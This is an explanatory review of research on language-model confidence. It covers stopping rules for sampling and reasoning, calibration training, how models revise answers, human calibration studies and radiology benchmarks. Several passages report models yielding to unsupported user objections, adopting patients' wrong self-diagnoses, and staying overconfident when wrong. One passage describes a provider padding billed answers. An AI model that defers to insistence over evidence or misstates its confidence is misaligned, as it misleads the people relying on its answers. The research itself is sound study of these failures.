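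On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. At the 65% threshold, 45.7% of the answers the checker released were wrong, above the break-even limit of 35%. At the 85% threshold, 33.8% were wrong, above the limit of 15%.

Some of those answers were right, but the automatic marking rejected them because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the checker's score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004. The margin of error includes zero, so it is unclear whether the checker did worse there than never answering, but there is no evidence that it did better.

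## When does a model stop reasoning, and what makes it change its answer?

A trained checker like the one Terven and colleagues built decides whether to release an existing answer. A system can also keep working on the question, by sampling another answer or letting the model reason longer, but then it needs a rule for when to stop.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classical stopping rule during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. An inspector who tests a fixed number of shells from every batch wastes shells when the first few already give a clear result. In Wald's *sequential test*, the inspector updates the odds that the batch is good after each shell and stops once they pass an upper or lower bound. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

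The rule also works for repeated answers. Suppose a model asked about the Rosenblatt Award always names either Sugeno or Inose, and that each sample is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Before sampling, the two names are equally likely to be correct. Each vote for Sugeno multiplies the odds in his favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote for Inose divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on the lead:

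odds = (7/3)^lead.

| Lead at which the system stops | Odds | Confidence | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 97% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 99% | 12.1 |

A score of 3–0 and a score of 10–7 both give 93%, because opposing votes cancel. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, state the general rule for two answers. If each sample is right with probability p and the required confidence is t, the system should stop when the lead reaches

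ln(t/(1 − t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. For t = 95% this gives 3.5, so the system needs a lead of four. A vote with a fixed number of samples would need 19 of them to be as reliable as this rule is with an average of 9.3.

### When the samples share an error

Samples from one model share its consistent errors, so they are not independent evidence about the truth. If most samples give Inose as the answer, more samples will only widen his lead. The rule finds the model's most frequent answer, which is how Huang and colleagues define the task, but that answer may be wrong.

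Suppose that on 80% of questions each sample is right 80% of the time, and on the other 20% the model leans towards one wrong answer and is right only 30% of the time. A single sample is still right 70% of the time overall. But a system that stops at a lead of three is now right 80.2% of the time instead of 93%. Waiting for a lead of four raises that only to 80.3%, because on a fifth of the questions the leading answer is usually wrong.

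Real models show a similar ceiling. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-8B, on 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. A single attempt was right 58.1% of the time, and a majority vote over 512 attempts was right 69.6%. If every attempt had an independent 58.1% chance of being right, the vote would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

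One way to reduce shared errors is to vary how the model solves a problem. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solutions written in words and solutions written as programs, and treats agreement between the two as strong evidence that the answer is correct. An arithmetic slip in the prose is unlikely to recur in the program, but a false belief about who won an award could easily appear in both.

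### Stopping when the answers agree

In practice, nobody knows in advance how often a model will answer a question correctly. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) proposes Adaptive-Consistency, which initially treats every possible share for the leading answer as equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the leader's true share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. The system stops sampling when this share is sufficiently likely to exceed one half.

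A score of 3–0 gives 94% confidence and 4–0 gives 97%, so a system that requires 95% will stop after four matching answers. Unlike in Wald's test, the confidence depends on the number of disagreements as well as the lead. The same three-answer lead gives only 86% at 5–2 and 76% at 10–7, because the disagreements suggest that the model has no strong preference. Aggarwal and colleagues reported that the method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than a fixed vote, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1% on average.

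Huang and colleagues later refined the rule by using a model's past answers to similar problems to estimate how concentrated its answers usually are, which lets the system stop sooner. They prove that as the required confidence approaches 100%, tracking only three counts (votes for the leader, the runner-up and everything else combined) lets the system stop as quickly as a full calculation would. *CITE* (2026) deals with open-ended questions, where the leading answer may be well ahead of every rival and still have less than half the votes. A rule that waits for an absolute majority might never stop on such questions, so *CITE* tests only whether the answer is the most frequent one.

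According to research that *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites, the number of samples a vote needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two leading answers. When the gap is half as large, a vote needs about four times as many samples, but a reliable checker that picks the best answer instead needs only about twice as many.

The user may also have to trust someone else to apply the rule. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how a provider that charges for each generated answer could produce more answers than the rule requires and make every extra one look necessary.

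### Ending a chain of reasoning early

Software can interrupt a model during a single chain of reasoning and ask for its current answer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DEER, that does this at words such as "Wait", which often mark the start of a new line of thought. DEER replaces the word with a prompt for a final answer and computes the confidence of the resulting *trial answer* as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the confidence is above 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning, as it would after "Michio Sugeno", which scores 0.70 by this measure.

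Models often reason for longer than they need to. Yang and colleagues stopped a model after a fifth of its reasoning steps, and it still correctly answered 60.8% of the questions it had got right with full reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 35.1%. On a few questions, further reasoning led the model from a correct answer to a wrong one.

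Across five tests, DEER shortened the output of three models by 19% to 43% and raised their average accuracy by about one to five points. The results on single tests are less certain. Qwen3-14B improved from 70.0% to 76.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a gain of eight correct answers in 120 attempts. On GPQA it used 61% fewer tokens but fell from 60.1% to 57.6%, a loss of five questions out of 198. Dynasor-CoT, a more cautious method that waits until three trial answers in a row agree, cut token use by only 7% to 16%.

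DEER can't stop a chain that never becomes confident, and those chains are the longest. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that chains ending in a right answer took 12,000 tokens on average, compared with more than 25,000 for chains ending in a wrong one. Their method, CoDE-Stop, also ends a chain when its confidence has been low or unstable for too long. It marks a step as unstable if

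2 × current confidence − previous confidence < 0.55.

The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the last change repeated. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, which marks the step as unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 gives 0.80, which does not. The method adds up the unstable steps, giving more weight to early ones, and stops the chain when the total passes a limit. It used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with accuracy close to that of other early-stopping methods.

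CoDE-Stop can end a chain of reasoning because the model is confident or because its reasoning isn't making progress. It prompts the model for a final answer the same way in both cases, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell which one occurred. Answers from stalled reasoning are much more likely to be wrong. A system could record why it stopped without extra computation, and then abstain or search if the reasoning had stalled.

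Other methods use the model's activations instead of its token probabilities. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trains a probe to score each intermediate answer and stops at the first one whose score passes a threshold. *LYNX* (2025) adds a statistical limit on how often the system stops too soon, and reports efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3.3 times.

#### Dropping whole chains

Fu and colleagues combine voting with early stopping. Their method, DeepConf, measures how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few next tokens, averages this over stretches of 2,048 tokens, and scores each chain by its least confident stretch. It first runs 16 complete chains on a problem and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It ends any later chain whose score drops below the cut-off. The remaining chains vote, with more weight for the confident ones. Sampling stops when one answer has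 95% of the weighted vote or after 512 chains.

The table compares a full vote over 512 chains with the strict version of DeepConf, which sets its cut-off to keep roughly the most confident tenth of chains.

| Model | Competition | Full vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
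| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |

The reduction in tokens is large because the full vote uses so many. Even after an 85% reduction, GPT-OSS-120B used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, the equivalent of 78 complete chains.

Filtering a model's reasoning chains by confidence can sometimes correct an error that most of the chains share. When Fu and colleagues kept only the tenth of DeepSeek-8B's chains that were most confident near the end, its accuracy on HMMT rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, so on some problems the most confident chains were right when the majority was wrong. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. They attribute such losses to problems on which the model is confident but wrong. A looser filter that keeps about nine tenths of the chains saved 18% to 59% of the tokens and barely changed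 accuracy.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Early-exit methods measure a model's confidence while it reasons. CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, instead trains a model to state its confidence twice, once after reading the question and once after answering. The two figures have different targets. If a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the target for the first figure is 62.5% in all eight. The target for the second is 100% in the five attempts that succeeded and 0% in the three that failed. Training penalizes each figure by its squared distance from its target.

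Training both estimates at once didn't work at first. The target for the first estimate is the same for every attempt at a question, so its reward varied little and had much less effect on training than the other rewards. The model began giving only a handful of values for its first estimate and continued to do so. Finlay and colleagues fixed this by training the first estimate alone for a while before adding the second.

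On mathematics problems, the second confidence figure from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER had an expected calibration error of 3% and an AUROC of 0.81. The lowest calibration error among methods that ask for confidence only once was 6%. When the same model was trained only to get answers right, its error was 21% and its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER lowered accuracy by about one point compared with training only for correct answers.

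To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them. The swap raised a 30-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 2% to 9% on mathematics and from 11% to 26% on trivia. In the smaller model, it made almost no difference on mathematics but made results worse on other subjects.

The second figure also depends on the answer. On question sets outside its training, the smaller model's confidence changed in the right direction, but only slightly, rising by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong. On SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time, its calibration error was still 30% and its Brier score was 0.163. Stating 5% confidence for every answer would have given a better Brier score of about 0.05.

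The first figure can still be useful on its own, because a system that expects to fail could search the web instead of reasoning for thousands of tokens first.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Yoon and colleagues found better calibration in reasoning models, while Mei and colleagues found growing overconfidence. Both findings can be right, since some reasoning may improve calibration and too much may harm it. Length is also a poor guide to the effect of reasoning, because models write longer chains on harder questions, which they get wrong more often anyway.

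Interrupting the same chain at several points avoids that problem. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, confidence in the trial answer tended to rise as the chain grew, even in chains that ended in a wrong answer. Right and wrong chains were easiest to tell apart in the early steps, and their confidence overlapped more later.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence rises on wrong chains. Suppose that early trial answers have 20% confidence and are right 20% of the time, and late ones have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated at both points, yet its confidence has also risen on the 40% of chains that end in a wrong answer. The overlap is more worrying because it means that late confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. A threshold of 95% will then let through more wrong answers from long chains than from short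 ones. CoDE-Stop therefore requires slightly more confidence after the first steps.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while the confidence a model reports in words reflects how ready it is to commit to one. If so, a model that has reasoned its way to a single answer may report high confidence because it has finished choosing, even if that answer is wrong.

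### What happens when a model sees its own answer

The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues measured how well models reconsider an answer when given new information. They asked Gemma 3 12B, for example, whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and recorded its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked for a final choice under 36 conditions. The conditions varied whether the model could see its first answer, whether a message from an invented adviser agreed with that answer, contradicted it or was missing, and which of six accuracy ratings, from 50% to 100%, the adviser was given. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each condition.

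Because a language model keeps no memory between separate prompts, researchers can remove its first answer by hiding it. They couldn't do this with human participants, who would remember what they had said.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when there was no advice against it. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

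The researchers compared Gemma's final confidence with what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in 25.3, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says 16.8. The odds should fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, so Gemma should keep its answer with 63% confidence, 17 points less than before. But when its answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice changed its confidence by close to the correct amount, at 1.1 times.

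The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Contradicts | −30 | +9 |

The +9 in the bottom right corner comes from two large errors in opposite directions, even though it looks like good judgement. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave the opposing advice twice the weight it deserved, even after they subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

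They also tested several explanations for why the model tended to keep an answer it could see. One was that it simply copied the answer. To check, they asked which of two numbers was even, a task Gemma always got right, and presented the wrong number as Gemma's own answer. Gemma replaced it in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, so its answer still depended on the question. But it kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time. In another test, they invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt so the model didn't have to rely on memory, and the effect was just as strong.

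The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of those cases, about the same as when the answer was hidden. A developer who wants a model to review its own work could therefore present that work as another model's.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, but the researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because its token probabilities weren't available. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice. All of these models are at least a year old, and the questions had fixed options, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a current chatbot that writes free text.

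### Revising on evidence and yielding to insistence

A model that changes its answer after an objection may be responding to evidence or just giving way. How strongly an objection counts as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the answer were wrong. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every reply, the question is no evidence of an error, and the model's confidence shouldn't change. Suppose another user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection from this user is three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so a model that was 80% confident should drop to 57%. It should still keep its answer, but it has a good reason to check.

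If the user repeats the objection twice without adding anything, the model's confidence should stay at 57%. If the model treated each repetition as new evidence, its confidence would fall to 13%. This is the same mistake as treating samples that share an error as independent.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model yields to disagreement even when the advice is worthless. On two-option questions, they gave Gemma advice that was right 50% of the time, and the prompt said that 50% was chance. With its first answer hidden, Gemma still switched more often than not when the advice contradicted it, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. That threshold rose to 92% when the adviser's accuracy was 60%, and to 96% when it was 70%. By Bayes' rule, thresholds of 60% and 70% would have been enough. Better advice changed more answers, so the model was using the evidence, but it also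 gave weight to disagreement itself.

The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer. They don't think flattery explains everything, because a model that only flattered would also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma hardly did.

Models also often change their answers when openly challenged. Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that their answers to mathematical and medical questions were wrong. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%.

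The 44% doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because a model that abandoned every answer on request would also correct many errors if it had made many. A fair test has to include both right and wrong answers, and objections both with and without good reasons. In *SycEval*, objections that came with a citation were the most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. This failure differs from yielding to insistence, because a real citation would be a good reason to reconsider, and a model without a search tool can't check whether the citation is real.

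A user's belief can also sway a model before it has answered. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who had already misdiagnosed themselves. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 39 points for ChatGPT-3.5 and by 7 to 9 points for the more capable GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When ChatGPT-3.5 made an error, it gave the patient's wrong diagnosis 81% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. All of these models, like those in *SycEval*, are now several generations old.

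Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that when a user objects without giving a reason, a chatbot could respond better by answering the question again in a fresh context, without its first reply or the objection. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when it could see neither its earlier answer nor any advice. If the objection includes a reason that can be checked, the chatbot should check it. A fresh attempt will repeat any error the model makes every time, so for a fact such as the name of an award winner, a web search would be more useful than asking the same model again.

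## How do people's confidence and humility compare?

Psychologists were measuring how well people's confidence matches their accuracy decades before anyone tried it on a language model. In the usual experiment, a person chooses between two answers and states the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study of 71 people for the US Office of Naval Research, opens with a typical question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal? (The Suez Canal is, by more than 100 kilometres.)

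*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed this research up to 1980. The most common finding was overconfidence, especially on hard questions. In an experiment Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, participants judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. Other participants predicted whether 12 shares would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, with an average confidence of 65%.

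People's confidence was least reliable when they were nearly certain. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and let them express their confidence as odds. Odds of 100 to 1 mean 99% confidence, but people who gave those odds were right only about 73% of the time, which would justify odds of less than 3 to 1. In a follow-up, most participants were willing to bet on their odds. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges instead, such as a lower and an upper limit for the number of cars imported into the United States. Participants were supposed to be 98% sure that each range contained the true figure, so about 2% of the ranges should have missed it, but about 43% did.

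### The hard-easy effect

In the 1977 experiments, overconfidence shrank as questions became easier, and people who were right more than about 80% of the time tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*, and language models show it too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

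Some of this effect can appear even when a person's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of hard, medium and easy questions, and a contestant gets 60%, 75% and 90% of them right, respectively. She recognises half of the hard questions as hard and half of the easy ones as easy, and states 60% and 90% confidence for those. She states 75% for everything else.

| Questions | Right | Average confidence | Difference |
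|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 67.5% | +7.5 |
| Medium | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Easy | 90% | 82.5% | −7.5 |

Suppose a person is perfectly calibrated, so her 75% answers are right 75% of the time. Some of those questions are harder than she realised and others are easier, but the errors cancel out. A researcher who sorts the questions by difficulty will still find her overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of this pattern in people.

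Researchers can also create overconfidence by choosing tricky questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked German students which of two cities had more people, picking the cities at random from all the large ones in West Germany. The students' average confidence was within about one percentage point of their accuracy. On an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions, the same students were overconfident by about 14 points. Random selection doesn't always remove overconfidence. When Griffin and Tversky (1992) picked pairs of American states at random and asked which had the higher rate of high-school graduation, people were right about half the time, but their average confidence was roughly two-thirds.

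Michael and colleagues built a test for models, LifeEval, that avoids both objections. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the true probability, so nobody has to choose tricky questions. The width of the range shows how hard each question is.

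The hard-easy effect persisted. When the prediction had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. But models with nearly equal scores differed greatly in calibration. The five reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the six chat models 52.8%, out of a best possible 56.8%. The expected calibration error was 4% for the reasoning models and 15% for the chat models. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 in the chat models. It would rise by ten points in a model that made the best possible predictions but whose stated confidence didn't vary with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, came very close to that rate. Its stated confidence averaged 80% for predictions that were right 53% of the time.

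Regression to the mean may describe these results without excusing them. The quiz contestant couldn't tell which questions were hard, but the chat models had the range available and mostly failed to use it.

### Who is well calibrated?

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. The US National Weather Service has included a probability of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. In a 1977 paper, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared forecasts from Chicago with the weather that followed and found that the forecast probabilities were close to how often it rained. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, for example, it rained about 30% of the time.

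Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed to the forecasters' working conditions. Forecasters answer the same question every day, express the answer as a probability, and find out within hours whether it rained. Doctors often learn much later, if ever, whether a diagnosis was right. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked doctors for the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia, then checked with chest X-rays. Only about a fifth of the patients given a probability of nearly 90% had it. The doctors may have reported high figures because missing a case is worse than suspecting one needlessly, which would make the figures poor estimates even if the decisions were sound.

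Political experts also did badly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them over about two decades, and events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. He and Barbara Mellers then ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. They could update their forecasts as news came in, and they received Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

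Under these conditions, ordinary volunteers were nearly calibrated. Moore and colleagues (2017) analysed three years of the tournament and found only about three percentage points of overconfidence, most of it in the most confident forecasts. A training course of less than an hour taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, and it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The organisers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into their own teams. These forecasters stayed well ahead of the average in the second year, which suggests that their first-year results were not mostly luck.

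Practice in a laboratory can improve calibration too. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people repeated sessions of questions with detailed feedback about their calibration. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. Participants improved with training, and three sessions worked about as well as the longer course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Wang and colleagues' training of language models had a similar limit, leaving a larger calibration error on other subjects than on mathematics.

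Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a person whose probabilities are consistent, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, should always expect to be calibrated. If it has rained on only half of the days when she forecast an 80% chance of rain, she will know this and take it into account. Without feedback, she can expect to be calibrated over a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent.

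Suppose a tourist uses an old map to answer ten questions about which streets are closed to cars. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the map is up to date. If it is, all ten answers are right, and if it isn't, all ten are wrong. It is reasonable for him to state 80% confidence in each answer, but someone who saw only those ten answers would call him badly calibrated either way, because he would score 100% or 0%. If he learned that the first answer was wrong, he could correct the other nine.

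Kadane and Lichtenstein thought their argument did not invalidate the earlier findings of widespread overconfidence, but they doubted that training people to be calibrated was worth the effort. The later tournaments suggest they were too pessimistic about training, at least for people who keep receiving scores.

### What is epistemic humility?

Philosophers and psychologists usually call humility about knowledge *intellectual humility*. In *Intellectual Humility: Owning Our Limitations* (2017), Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder define it as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. A limitation can be a gap in knowledge, a poor memory or a habit of jumping to conclusions. To own a limitation, a person has to believe it exists, admit it when it matters, care about it, and try to correct it or keep it from doing harm. A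 surgeon who knows he performs a certain operation badly and keeps doing it anyway lacks humility, even though his view of himself is accurate.

The word "properly" rules out excess. Whitcomb and colleagues call a person servile if she dwells too much on her limitations and defers to everyone. Humility is therefore compatible with great confidence. A mathematician who has checked a short proof many times can be humble without pretending that it might be wrong.

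In their introduction to the subject from the same year, Ian Church and Peter Samuelson prefer a definition much closer to calibration, in which a humble person accurately judges how well supported her beliefs are. By that definition, the surgeon is humble about his skill. I think most people would disagree, which is a point in favour of Whitcomb and colleagues.

Psychologists mostly measure humility with questionnaires. Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse (2016) use 22 statements that cover openness to revising one's views, respect for other people's views, keeping one's ego out of disagreements, and lack of overconfidence. Mark Leary and colleagues (2017) use six, about whether people question their own opinions and reconsider them in light of new evidence. In one of their studies, people who scored high were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A weakness of these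 questionnaires is that an arrogant person may sincerely claim to be humble. A language model's replies would be even weaker evidence of humility, because the model could produce humble statements by imitating its training text.

Jane Friedman's work on suspending judgment deals with questions that remain open. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), she points out that lacking a belief isn't enough to suspend judgment. Someone who has never heard of the Rosenblatt Award has no belief about who won it in 2010, but hasn't suspended judgment about it either. Suspension is an attitude towards a question. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), she argues that people suspend judgment about a question exactly when they are inquiring into it. Critics reply that people can be agnostic about something, such as whether the number of stars is even, without any plan to find out. But Friedman means inquiry in a weak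 sense. People must keep the question on their agenda, so that they would notice relevant evidence, but they don't have to be actively looking for it.

Friedman also denies that suspending judgment is the same as being moderately confident. Someone may be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads and 50% confident that Sugeno won the award. Both figures may be calibrated, but the person could look up only the second answer now.

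### Calibrated without humility, humble without calibration

A system that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as with the constant 69% in the earlier example, is calibrated. But by Whitcomb and colleagues' definition, it attends to only one limitation, its overall error rate, and not to the particular gaps that cause its errors.

The opposite failure is to hedge everything. Suppose a pharmacist is right 95% of the time but adds "I'm only about 60% sure" to every answer. She sounds modest, but she is underconfident by 35 percentage points. Her customers must either check every answer, which wastes their time, or learn to ignore the warning, even on the few occasions when it matters.

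Someone can also know her limits well but state inaccurate confidence levels. A doctor might say she is 99% sure of her firm diagnoses and 90% sure of her shaky ones, when she is right 90% and 50% of the time. She is badly calibrated, but if she refers every shaky case to a specialist, her patients are safer than they would be with a doctor who states an accurate 70% for every patient and refers nobody.

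Finally, accurate confidence is of little use if it doesn't affect what an agent does. An agent could correctly report 30% confidence that Inose won the award and still send out the press release with his name in it. Nobody can observe whether a language model cares about its limitations, so researchers can test only the behavioural part of humility, which is whether the model checks, asks, declines or hands over when its confidence is low.

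A model's confidence also may not reflect its own limitations at all. A model could predict its failures just by recognising questions that are hard for everybody. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests this by asking several models, before they attempt a problem, whether they can solve it without a piece of helpful context, and comparing their judgments. It finds no sign of self-knowledge specific to each model. Such judgments could be well calibrated where a model finds the same things hard as other models do, but fail where it has a weakness of its own.

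### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both how well they would do. In the first study, 502 people predicted the results of American football games. They got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. In the second study, people predicted the winners of nine Oscars. On average, they got 3.7 right and estimated 4.3, while Gemini got 6.1 right and estimated 6.1. Neither study shows a consistent advantage for people or machines, and the chatbots made few predictions.

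In the third study, a drawing game, each player saw 20 rough sketches and guessed what they showed. Players gave one estimate before the task, following a short practice round, and another after it.

| | Right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates improved with experience. Their average error fell from 3.0 sketches before the game to 2.4 after it, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.5 to 3.7. Gemini recognised about one sketch in 20, then estimated that it had recognised 14.

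Confidence in single guesses, however, separated right guesses from wrong ones about equally well for people, ChatGPT and Gemini, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74, although Gemini's figure rests on very few right guesses. Gemini's confidence therefore partly reflected which sketches were easier, but hardly reflected how badly it was doing overall, as one would expect if its confidence came from the sketches and not from its own performance. The same sketches were hard for both people and ChatGPT, and both were confident about the same ones.

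Cash and colleagues suggest that people use cues that chatbots lack, such as noticing that an answer was slow to come to mind. That may be right for these models, which date from the first half of 2024, but it isn't a fixed limit. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state a second confidence estimate after answering, and these estimates were well calibrated on mathematics problems.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with earlier data on people and found that the models' confidence varied less with task difficulty than people's did. When the prompt told a model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, its stated confidence followed stereotypes, even where its accuracy stayed the same. Asking for the confidence estimate separately from the answer reduced overconfidence on hard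 tasks.

### Radiologists and models

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests radiologists, trainees and AI models on difficult medical images. The first version had 50 cases and measured only accuracy. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that qualified radiologists got 83% right, Gemini 3.0 Pro 51%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%.

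RadLE 2.0, a 200-case test from July 2026, scores confidence along with accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each of 16 models rated its confidence in every diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one given with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758.

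Gemini 3 Pro was right more often than any other model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy, but it must have scored at least 230 points below them, since Fable 5 had the highest score of any model. Most of that gap came from how confident Gemini was in its right and wrong answers and how often it declined to answer. Several models would have scored better by answering fewer cases. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine tried nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to hand a case to a radiologist.

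However, the score measures only whether a system can tell if an answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which is narrower than calibration. With ten points at stake, a diagnosis that is 60% likely to be right gains 6 − 4 = 2 points on average at full confidence. If the lower confidence levels also gain and lose equal amounts, the same diagnosis would gain only 1 point at half confidence. A system would then get the highest average score by claiming full confidence whenever it was more than 50% sure and otherwise saying "I don't know", so honestly reporting 60% confidence would lower its score.

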